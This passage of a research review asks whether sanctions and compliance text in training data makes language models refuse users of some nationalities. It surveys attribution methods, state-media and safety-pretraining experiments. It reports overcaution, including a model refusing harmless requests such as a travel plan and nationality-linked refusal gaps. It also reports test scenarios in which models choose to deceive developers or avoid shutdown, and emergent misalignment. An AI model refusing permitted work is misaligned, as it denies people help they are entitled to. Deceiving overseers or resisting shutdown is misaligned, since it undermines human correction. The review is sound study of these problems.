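The most relevant completed study is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, in which Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) counted political content in the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose corpora do not overlap. They randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining data and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of them broke ties.

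They then compared positions in the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For the data, they subtracted the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it and divided the result by the sum of the two. For the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, varied the wording and instructions, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement.

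| Dataset | Stage and model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Correlation with model's positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 0.66 (not significant) |
| SFT data | Supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 0.96 |
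| DPO data | Preference training, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 0.93 |

On average, 5.4% of pretraining documents were politically engaged, compared with 2.46% of post-training documents. The politically engaged documents in post-training were more one-sided, with more than four left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. These figures are approximate because the classifier that labeled the documents missed 41% of left-leaning articles in a test set of news articles and labeled 14% of neutral ones as partisan.

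The correlation between data and models averaged 0.88 and was already strong for Olmo 3's base model. This supports the general idea that a model's positions can come from pretraining text, but each correlation rests on only eight policy issues. The pretraining datasets also correlated with one another, at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2 would probably have matched Olmo 3's data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that their results do not establish causation.

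The same method would be harder to apply to sanctions. If one document in 10,000 were compliance text, a random sample of 500,000 would contain only about 50, too few to compare six countries. Researchers would have to search for phrases first. Waight and colleagues used a different kind of search to look for Chinese state media in an open dataset and reported a match rate of 1.64%.

Even a perfect count of denial text would not show whether it causes refusals. With six countries, the correlation between the two would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Safety tuning or a lack of data could also explain a strong correlation, since both predict less help for some of the same countries.

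The amount of text is also a poor guide to its effect. Training changes a model's weights less when the model already predicts the next token well, so the thousandth copy of a standard clause should teach it much less than the first. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier research finding that repeating documents more than a handful of times brings rapidly diminishing returns. Timing may also matter. Ettinger and colleagues save small but valuable sources for the later stage of pretraining because such sources may have little effect among trillions of other tokens. A few thousand sanctions notices in that later stage could influence a model more than a much larger number spread through the main corpus, but a single total for all the training data would not separate the two stages.

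## Data attribution: tracing a refusal back to training examples

Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output. For a refusal, they could in principle show whether the model learned it from a sanctions notice, a safety example or an ordinary news story, which corpus counts can't show. No attribution study appears to have examined refusals linked to nationality, so the evidence here bears only by analogy on whether compliance text causes them.

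### How influence functions work

The ideal way to test a training example's effect is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes. Retraining for each of billions of documents is impractical, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result from the finished model.

The calculation starts with a query, q, which is the behavior to explain, such as a request from an Iranian user followed by a refusal. The loss on q is low if the model assigns that refusal a high probability. The gradient of this loss, g(q), has one number for each of the model's weights, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The loss on a training document z has its own gradient, g(z). The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights change, or roughly how much changing the weights would raise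 it.

In theory, training stops at a minimum of the average loss, where the gradient is zero. If document z then gets a small extra weight ε, the minimum moves by about −ε H⁻¹ g(z). The document pushes the model's weights toward values that lower its own loss, and the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, shrinks the movement where the curvature is high. Multiplying this movement by g(q) gives the change in the loss on the query, and dividing by ε gives the influence:

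influence(z, q) = −g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

A negative influence means that giving z more weight would make the refusal more likely. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. Other papers drop the minus sign because they measure the effect of removing z.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The curvature is 4 for the first and 1 for the second, so H = diag(4, 1). The query gradient is (1, 1).

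| Document | Gradient | H⁻¹ × gradient | Influence | Influence if H is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) | −0.5 | −2 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 | −1 |

Document B has half the gradient of document A but twice the influence, because A's gradient falls on a weight where the training loss has high curvature, meaning that the loss rises sharply if the weight changes. Ignoring the curvature would reverse the ranking. In a training set of 1,000 documents, removing B would raise the loss on the query by about 0.001.

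### How accurate the estimates are

A real model has billions of weights, and the number of entries in its Hessian is the square of that number, so researchers have to approximate the Hessian. Training also rarely reaches a true minimum. In an experiment with a small network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that random variation between training runs hid the effect of removing one example, which appeared only in averages over many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to check the effects of 50 examples.

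In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on pretraining data more directly. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact. They kept the test items that the model trained on all the data got right and the one trained without those sentences got wrong, and checked whether the influence functions could find the removed sentences.

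For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the pattern. The share was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", although a simple word-matching search found the reflexives perfectly. These figures come from one training run per model, so they could change with another random seed.

The results for facts matter most here, because "Iranians are refused service" links two things, just as "Paris is the capital of France" does. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two linked entities, and 19% mentioned both. An influence function applied to a refusal of an Iranian user might therefore return many ordinary pages about Iran and few that mention denial of service. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on these facts only from 20.5% to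 17.3%. A model might similarly associate Iranians with denial of service without having trained on many notices that say so.

### Refusal as a target

A single refusal is a poor query for influence functions, which tend to give higher scores to training text with similar wording. If the refusal mentions sanctions, sanctions notices will probably score highly whether or not they taught the model to refuse. Shared vocabulary alone could therefore make an attribution study appear to confirm that compliance text caused the refusal.

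Kowal and colleagues replace the query's gradient with the gradient of the model's activity along an internal direction that represents a behavior, such as refusal. They tested this method on fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were bad, including harmful medical advice and insecure code. When they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model, an AI judge rated its answers less "evil". Their method did best of the four they compared.

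Sindlinger and colleagues measure a training sentence's influence on the correct version of a test sentence, then subtract its influence on an incorrect version. The same method could compare a document's influence on the refusal of an Iranian user with its influence on the refusal of a Portuguese user who makes the same request. For documents that make the model refuse everybody, the two influences would largely cancel out, leaving the documents that affect the two users differently.

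*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) is the most detailed attribution work on refusal. It covers fine-tuning, not pretraining, and the starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had already been through post-training. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable features, and kept 75 features that differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a linear formula that uses those features to predict the log-probability that the model will begin its answer with "I can't". They call the formula's coefficients the "symbolic policy".

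The next step was to update the model on 200 training pairs, one pair at a time. Half were harmful prompts with refusals, and half were harmless prompts with helpful answers. Each update can change the policy by changing the features a prompt activates or how likely the model is to refuse. The method estimates both effects and adds them to find how far the pair moved each coefficient.

One feature responded to requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups. The prompt-and-answer pair that pushed it furthest toward refusal was a refusal to "Identify the reasons why someone cannot speak English". A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog also pushed it toward refusal. The safety-tuning account predicts this sort of spillover, but the result is a change in a formula's coefficient rather than an observed refusal of any group. The feature also responds to unrelated material, and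 all 200 pairs moved it toward refusal, including the harmless ones.

The formula is only a rough model of the behavior. On the mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.0%. It beat that baseline by a larger margin on a balanced set of harmful prompts, scoring 63.9% against 50%.

As a practical check, Habibi and colleagues removed the pairs that seemed to mainly affect the wrong features, then retrained the model. The table gives results for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with counts calculated from the reported precision and recall.

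| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 |
| Pairs removed by a numerical rule | 96 | 36 |
| Pairs removed after human review | 96 | 28 |

Human review of the flagged pairs reduced over-refusal, while the numerical rule barely helped. But the experiment used one random seed and had no control that removed the same number of pairs at random, so part of the improvement could come from having fewer refusals in the training data.

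### When the evidence is thousands of near-copies

The influence of sanctions text is harder to trace than that of 200 distinct training pairs. If thousands of license agreements contain nearly the same clause, removing one changes almost nothing, because the model still learns the clause from the others. Each copy can therefore have a tiny influence even if removing them all would change the model's behavior a lot.

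The usual way to score a group is to add up the influences of its members. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, explain why this fails for similar documents. The sum overestimates the effect of adding them, because a second copy mostly repeats what the first one taught. It underestimates the effect of removing them, because the damage grows faster than the number removed. Their estimate of the effect of removing a group S from N documents adds an interaction term to the sum:

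change in query loss ≈ (1/N) g(q)ᵀ u + (1/2N²) uᵀ H_q u

Here u is the sum of H⁻¹ g(z) over the documents in S, and H_q is the curvature of the query's own loss. In the two-weight example, suppose the 1,000 documents include 200 copies of document B and H_q is 5 for the second weight. For one copy, the first term is 0.001 and the interaction term is only 0.0000025. For all 200, the first term is 0.2 and the interaction term is 0.1, so including the interaction raises the estimated effect of removing them from 0.2 to 0.3. If 200 more copies are added instead, the first term changes sign but the interaction term does not, so the estimated reduction in the query's loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

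Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with actual retraining on six small tasks, using groups of examples chosen to be similar. The new term improved the rank correlation on every task, by up to 0.67. They also used influence scores to choose instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average test result of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 66.9 for selection that allowed for overlap. Similarly, the ten documents with the most influence on a refusal could all be copies of the same export clause.

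Influence can also be spread across documents that are not copies. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on literary texts. They updated each model on the training passages their method ranked as most influential and measured how much the probability of a generated sentence changed. For Wikipedia, the effect was largest with only the top passage. For literature, it was almost five times as large with the top 20 passages as with the top one. A tendency to deny service may be more like a writing style than a single fact and, if so, looking for one responsible document would be a mistake.

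### Measuring density instead

Another approach is to measure how much of the training data lies close to a query, without scoring individual documents. An early example is *LMD3*, by Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024). An embedding model turns each piece of text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings are close together, and the density around a query is:

density(q) = (1/n) × the sum of K(x, q) over all n training texts x

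The function K is large when two texts are close and shrinks with distance. Ten thousand near-copies of a notice would therefore all add to the density, even if each one's influence were close to zero.

The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on data that included paraphrases or exact copies of 1,000 test questions. Density around those questions and the model's accuracy on them both rose. Because the team controlled the data, this is good evidence that nearby text improved the answers.

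The results for pretraining were weaker. The team split Pythia 6.9B's pretraining data into about 3.5 billion short segments. The model predicted text from the corpus slightly better where the density of nearby segments was higher, as measured by nearest neighbors, but the relationship reversed when the team measured density using a random sample of segments. Density had no reliable relationship with how well the model predicted multiple-choice test questions, though the model predicted the correct answers slightly better where density was higher.

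A study of sanctions could compare the density of training text around "We cannot serve customers in Iran" with the density around the same sentence about Portugal. But notices about Iran and Cuba may be very close together in the embedding space, as may a notice and a complaint about it. More text about Iran in general could also raise the density, so the study would need to measure the density around a third sentence, such as "We are happy to serve customers in Iran".

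### Different methods give different answers

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models, or shared words. For each pair of methods, the researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training documents the other would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for pairs within the same family. Between families, only the word-based and embedding methods predicted each other's rankings with more than 65% accuracy.

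Low agreement doesn't show which method is right, since the comparison did not include retraining. It does mean that someone who wanted to show that sanctions text was, or was not, responsible could try several methods and report the most convenient result. Methods from three of the families also often grouped safety refusals with unrelated examples, such as answers about the model's knowledge-cutoff date, which have little in common with refusals except that neither involves solving a task. A search for the source of a nationality-linked refusal might therefore return training examples that have nothing to do with nationality, sanctions or harm.

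Documents that look like a plausible source of a behavior may not produce it when a model is trained on them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied models that behave badly in general after training on a narrow kind of bad advice. They identified internal features that drive this behavior and searched one million web documents for those that activated the features most. The top documents were about villains, domination and manipulation. But fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of such documents produced misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same material produced misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time, with 5% of answers incoherent in that case.

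Web pages about denied service could likewise rank highly in data attribution without making a chat model refuse anyone. But Vetter and colleagues added the documents only after post-training, so their result doesn't rule out an effect of such text during pretraining.

### Common topics that leave little trace

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, started instead from what fine-tuning had changed. They subtracted a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterward, then found the largest changes using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions ordered by size. They ran a million conversations through the model, and GPT-5.1 wrote a short label for each direction based on the conversations that matched it most and least.

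The labels for OLMo 7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series, could be compared with its post-training data. Political content made up 1.74% to 3.74% of the sampled examples, but none of the roughly 1,000 directions had a label mentioning politics. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only 0.10% to 0.13% of the examples, yet three directions matched them. A topic's share of the data was therefore a poor guide to whether it produced a detectable change.

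The same could be true of compliance text. The researchers found no political directions, but this is weak evidence because they searched for a keyword in labels of at most ten words, and a political change could be spread across directions with other labels.

### What a valid study would need

Attribution first requires a real gap in refusal rates to explain. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found such a gap in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which refused 46% of logic questions that used Indian names and 87% of those that used Japanese names. Compliance text does not explain this pattern well, since Japan is not under US sanctions and the model refused questions with Japanese names more often than those with Russian names. The pattern is also hard to trace to training examples because DeepSeek has not released the model's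 training data.

A fully open model such as Olmo 3 would be a better choice if it refused some nationalities more than others. Researchers could estimate how much different groups of training documents, such as sanctions rules, refusal notices, news about each country and safety examples, affect the difference in refusals between Iranian and Portuguese users. They should use attribution methods from at least two families. Comparing pretraining documents with post-training examples would take extra care, because the standard formula assumes one training objective and one minimum, while chat models are trained in several stages with different objectives.

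The last step would be to remove the group with the highest score, retrain and see whether the gap shrinks. Removing the same amount of random text would show how much the gap changes by chance, and removing pages that mention Iran but not denial would show whether the gap changes because the model has lost knowledge about the country. With the unmodified model, that makes four versions, or 20 training runs with five random seeds each. Testing documents one at a time would take far more runs, but pretraining a large model even once takes weeks, so a study would probably have to use much smaller models or retrain from a late checkpoint.

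## Training experiments: can text about denial produce denial?

Researchers can test how a kind of text affects a model by training one copy on it and another on something else, then comparing the two. Several teams have done this with propaganda, refusal dialogues and stories about AI, but apparently not with sanctions text, so their results apply here only by analogy.

The experiments bear on two separate claims. The first is that models learn to refuse from examples of refusal, so a model trained on many exchanges in which a company turns customers away becomes more likely to turn users away. The second is that models learn to act on rules from descriptions of them, so a model trained on a regulation about Iran starts applying it to Iranians who ask for help. A notice to a blocked customer is mostly an example of refusal, while a regulation only describes a rule, so the compliance-text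 account could be right about one and wrong about the other.

### Chinese state media as a test case

*State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) is the closest completed test of how web text changes a model's treatment of a country. In six studies, Waight, Yang and colleagues examined whether a government's control of its media changes what models write about that government, including models it does not regulate.

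They took two sets of articles of known origin, 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched for matches among about 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, counting a match when two documents shared enough five-word sequences. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, which is 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A search for compliance text that looked only at official and company websites could similarly miss most of the copies.

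The second study tested commercial models, whose training data is secret. The team took 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models had therefore probably trained on state media text. Researchers could use the same method to check for standard export clauses in training data, although a model can memorize a clause without acting on it.

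In the third study, the training experiment, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had been trained on very little Chinese. The first copy was trained on scripted news, the second on unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length, and the third on other Chinese web pages of similar length. The team saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave every saved copy the same fine-tuning on English instructions. GPT-4o then compared their answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a model that had received only the fine-tuning.

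After further training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favorable to China's government almost 80% of the time when questioned in Chinese. All three kinds of text had some effect, but scripted news had the largest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both said it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said China is a democratic country. The two control versions make the result convincing, because neither extra Chinese text nor extra news about the same events could account for all of the change.

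The next two studies looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared translated answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, compared with 52.8% for other questions. With an AI judge, the figure was higher for larger models, rising from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus, and from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party.

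The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Models tended to describe a government more favorably in the country's own language than in English if the country had less press freedom. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the effect is not limited to China.

The models in these audits are now old. Waight and colleagues repeated the memorization study, the audit with their own questions and the 37-country study on the newest models at the time of publication, and they present the results on the project's website. They did not repeat the training experiment on those models, though they had already repeated it on Llama 3.1.

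The team measured favorability, not refusals, and excluded refusals from two of the studies, including 37 answers in the audit of real users' questions. A model could become much more favorable toward China's government without becoming any more or less willing to help a Chinese user. The experiment shows that a small amount of one-sided text can change how a model describes a country, and that ordinary fine-tuning afterward does not necessarily undo the change. But Waight and colleagues note that text from late in training probably has more influence than earlier text, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models.

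They expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. Compliance text is consistently phrased, but its volume is uncertain, and much of it is in English, where it competes with an enormous amount of other writing about the same countries. Its effect is therefore likely to be weaker than that of scripted news in Chinese.

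### Refusals placed in pretraining

The main experiment on refusal is *Safety Pretraining*. Its developers added refusal dialogues and other safety text to the pretraining data of SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and tested what each kind of text contributed. After pretraining and safety fine-tuning, they trained each version of the model on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

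A model pretrained on ordinary web text did so 38.8% of the time. Pretraining only on the safest pages raised the rate to 43.8%. Rewriting harmful pages to add context lowered it to 33.6%, adding the refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1%, and adding articles about why such conduct is wrong lowered it to 20.0%. Demonstrations and descriptions both seem to have helped, but the developers added each kind of text on top of the previous ones, so the order may have affected the size of each improvement.

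Studies disagree about whether SafeLM also refuses harmless requests. Its developers tested it on 300 harmless requests about controversial subjects and found no loss of helpfulness, although they acknowledge a modest downside from over-refusal in their introduction. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 300 everyday requests and reported severe over-refusal. SafeLM scored 88.7% for helpfulness, compared with 93.7% for a model without safety pretraining. SafeLM refused to write a travel plan for Japan in a Shakespearean style, calling the style culturally inappropriate, and refused to help with a diaper advertisement.

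We can't attribute these refusals to pretraining, because SafeLM's post-training included safety examples with refusals, and the comparison model had different post-training data and about a sixth as much pretraining. Li and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, which inserts short safety verdicts between passages of pretraining text and scored 96.0% on the same test.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, and its results count against the idea that refusals in pretraining text make models refuse harmless requests. The team, which includes several of SafeLM's developers, added safety text from the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60% or not at all, and then gave every model the same post-training. Models that got the safety text earlier, and so processed more of it, were slightly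 more willing to answer harmless requests. They refused slightly more only when the team used a text generation method that discards continuations likely to be harmful. However, the safety text included rewritten pages as well as refusal dialogues, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the dialogues.

Sanctions notices might also affect a model's answers to other requests more than these dialogues did. In the dialogues, the assistant always declines something harmful and explains what is wrong with it, so the model can learn to treat harm as the cue for refusing. Customers turned away because of sanctions have usually asked for something ordinary, such as an account or a download, and often differ from the customers the company serves only in their country.

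A behavior learned in pretraining can also disappear. Li and colleagues trained one model with safety verdicts in its pretraining text but not in its post-training data. It resisted attacks no better than a model that had never trained on the verdicts, and on one test it did considerably worse. They attribute this to the large difference between the pretraining and post-training text. In the Pythia-1B experiment, however, safety text still raised refusals after ordinary post-training. The effects of pretraining text therefore don't always survive post-training, and sanctions text would need its own test.

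### How a refusal attaches to a word

The compliance-text account holds only if models learn to refuse in response to a particular cue. An experiment by Kim and Kim comes closest to testing this, though it used fine-tuning and its cues were words like "drug" and "steal".

The researchers took 256 harmful questions and wrote training answers that gave reasons for declining but no stock refusal. They then made five versions of the data, each with a stock refusal added only to the answers for one keyword, about 51 of the 256. For each keyword, they asked each trained model 50 harmless questions containing it. The table gives the share of these questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered.

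| Keyword in the question | No stock refusals in training | Stock refusals for this keyword | Stock refusals for a different keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For every keyword, the model answered the fewest harmless questions when that word had been paired with the stock refusals. The numbers are small (the drop for "kill" is three questions out of 50), and most of the drop for "money" occurred whichever keyword had the refusals. Still, about 51 examples were enough to turn a word into a cue for refusal. With "Iranian" in place of "drug", this would be very close to the compliance-text account, except that all the training questions were harmful, so the model was already learning to decline them.

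Uniform wording can also make a model answer fewer harmless questions. When every safety answer began with "Thank you for asking!" followed by reasons, the model answered only 44% of one set of harmless questions, close to the 39% reported earlier for stock refusals. Wording the refusal in 15 different ways raised that 39% to 55%. A fixed opening can therefore cause much of the loss in helpfulness even when it doesn't refuse anything. Compliance text is unusually uniform because it uses standard clauses, so it may be more harmful than its volume suggests.

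The model also answered more of the harmless questions when the training answers named the specific problem with each request (80%) than when they referred vaguely to "such a request" (66%). This again suggests that bare notices would do more damage than regulations.

### Descriptions that become behavior

Language models can learn a behavior from text that only describes it. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the relevant information is in the training data and not in the prompt. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, each with a different task, using 300 paraphrases of each description. It then prompted the models to respond as one of the chatbots without stating that chatbot's task. One chatbot, Pangolin, was described as speaking German, and a model prompted as Pangolin replied in German, as *Simple Mechanistic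 Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts. Larger models were better at this, including when they had to combine information from two documents.

A chatbot could in principle refuse Iranians in the same way. It could combine the fact that a company does not serve Iran, learned from its training data, with the fact that this company developed it. But this works only for text about the chatbot or its developer. A bank's terms of service describe the bank's behavior, and nothing in the Pangolin experiment suggests that a model would copy an institution unconnected to it.

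Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested descriptions on a much larger scale. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web data, and another on web data with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more models, the team added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The documents included news stories, research papers and science fiction.

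Each test question described a situation and offered the model two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The team had generated documents about similar situations for the questions based on articles, on average almost 2,800 of each kind per question, but none for the questions based on textbooks.

| Base model's training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
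|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations, unlike the small effect of the bad examples. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Afterward, when the system prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because post-training can correct a behavior more easily when the model already represents it clearly. However, adding the bad examples only near the end of pretraining caused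 a lasting increase in misaligned behavior.

This is the best evidence that descriptions can change what a model does after post-training, but it is hard to extend to sanctions. The documents were about AI, each showed why the AI acted as it did, and many closely resembled the test questions. The team also trained each model only once and used multiple-choice questions, which don't show how a model treats a user in conversation. But post-training data probably contains few examples that would correct refusals based on nationality, so post-training might reduce them less than it reduces deception.

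Emergent misalignment, the general bad behavior that Vetter and colleagues studied, is a different kind of spread. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarizes experiments that produced it by fine-tuning models on insecure code, risky financial advice or cheating on tasks. Fine-tuning can also have broad effects other than bad behavior. For example, a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it were living in the 19th century. CrowdStrike has suggested emergent misalignment as an explanation for DeepSeek-R1's insecure code.

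These experiments are a poor fit for compliance text because their training sets consisted of demonstrations, not rules, and a lawful sanctions notice is not an example of misconduct. If sanctions notices did affect a model this broadly, the bird-name result suggests that it would become overly cautious about legal risk and refuse more people of every nationality. That would make it less useful without necessarily creating a helpfulness gap between nationalities.

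### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to continue pretraining copies of one base model on different texts, as Waight and colleagues did, and then give every copy the same post-training. Comparing five kinds of text would distinguish between the main possibilities.

| Added text | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Notices and customer-service replies that deny service to people from sanctioned countries | Whether demonstrations of denial cause refusals |
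| Sanctions regulations and contract clauses, with their conditions | Whether descriptions of rules cause refusals |
| Text about the same countries and subjects that contains no denial | Whether mentioning the countries is enough |
| The same notices with unsanctioned countries substituted, such as Uruguay for Iran | Whether denial text can create a gap where there was none |
| Random web text | What further training does by itself |

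The version with substituted countries would be especially informative because safety data probably contains little about Uruguayans. If a model began to refuse them, neither safety tuning nor existing associations with war and weapons could easily explain it.

The amounts could follow Tice and colleagues, who also tried adding documents at the end of pretraining, in a continuation of 1 billion tokens that was half new text and half repeated training data. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for the model with good examples throughout. For sanctions, researchers should also try a smaller dose of about 50 million tokens, which is near the rough estimate given earlier for the amount of such text in a large web corpus.

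The experiment would take fairly little compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' full pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors. At the same rate, continuing pretraining for 1 billion tokens and then fine-tuning on 4 billion would take about 180 hours, not counting preference training. Five versions with five random seeds each would take about 4,500 hours, less than a quarter of one full run.

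Researchers should run the post-training both with and without safety examples, after checking those examples for country names. If a gap appeared only with the safety examples, the compliance-text and safety-tuning accounts would both be partly right, because the model would have learned the association with a country from sanctions text and the habit of refusing from safety training.

The test requests should be harmless and legal to answer, such as help with a CV or a chemistry exercise. Their wording should be identical except for the user's nationality. The nationalities should span the ranking by scope of US law, with Portuguese and Uruguayan for comparison. A separate set should vary residence, because a model that refuses an Iranian in Tehran but helps one in Toronto may have learned that the law depends on residence rather than nationality. Graders who can't see the nationality should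 record outright refusals, partial refusals and legal warnings. Before post-training, researchers can compare the probability that each version of the model assigns to a denial of service.

The quantity to measure is a difference between two gaps. If R is the refusal rate, the effect of denial text on Iranians is:

effect = (R for Iranians − R for Portuguese, after denial text) − (R for Iranians − R for Portuguese, after text without denial)

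Suppose the model trained on denial text refuses 8% of requests from Iranian users and 5% from Portuguese users, while the model trained on text without denial refuses 5% from each group. The effect is 3 percentage points. Researchers would need about 1,900 requests per nationality for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, if the answers were independent. Using the same requests for every nationality should reduce that number, but differences between training runs would add uncertainty.

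Researchers could also set the amount of denial text for each country. In real data, the countries with the most sanctions also tend to have the most coverage of weapons and war, which could also cause refusals. An experiment could include ten times as many notices about Cuba as about Iran, and then reverse the proportions. If the model refused more often for the country with more notices both times, the text would be the cause.

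Deleting compliance text from a corpus and retraining would be closer to how developers build models, but if the retrained model still helped some nationalities less, the result would be hard to interpret. Li and colleagues trained a small model on invented medical facts, after removing every statement that began with a harmful outcome and named a drug that causes it. When attacked, the model could still often name the drug, because it had trained on statements that began with the drug and gave the outcome. A model might likewise infer the content of the deleted compliance text from news and regulations.

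Continued pretraining, by contrast, probably exaggerates the influence of the added text. If 500 million tokens of sanctions notices made a model refuse to help Iranians, that would prove only that such text can cause a gap. The 50-million-token version would be a better guide to whether it does so in practice. If even the larger amount had no effect across several runs, a much smaller amount scattered through trillions of other tokens would be unlikely to explain the gaps in existing models.

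## Models before and after post-training

If compliance text causes a helpfulness gap, base models should already link some nationalities with being refused service, because most of that text is in the pretraining data. If a gap appears only after post-training, safety tuning or state alignment is the more obvious cause. Researchers can check when the gap appears by comparing a base model with the chat model built from it, or by testing the versions that some developers release after each training stage.

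Nobody appears to have compared refusals based on a user's nationality before and after post-training. The closest studies offer evidence only by analogy. They measure which country a model sides with in a dispute, how often it declines survey questions about the Middle East, and whether base models refuse harmful requests.

### Which country a model sides with

Bladon and Bent compared the base and chat versions of seven open models, three from Western developers (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu). They wrote 79 short scenarios about an incident between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. They asked in English, French and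 Chinese and swapped the order of the countries. The main results use the 31 scenarios in which the two questions usually produced opposite answers, as they should if a model favors one side.

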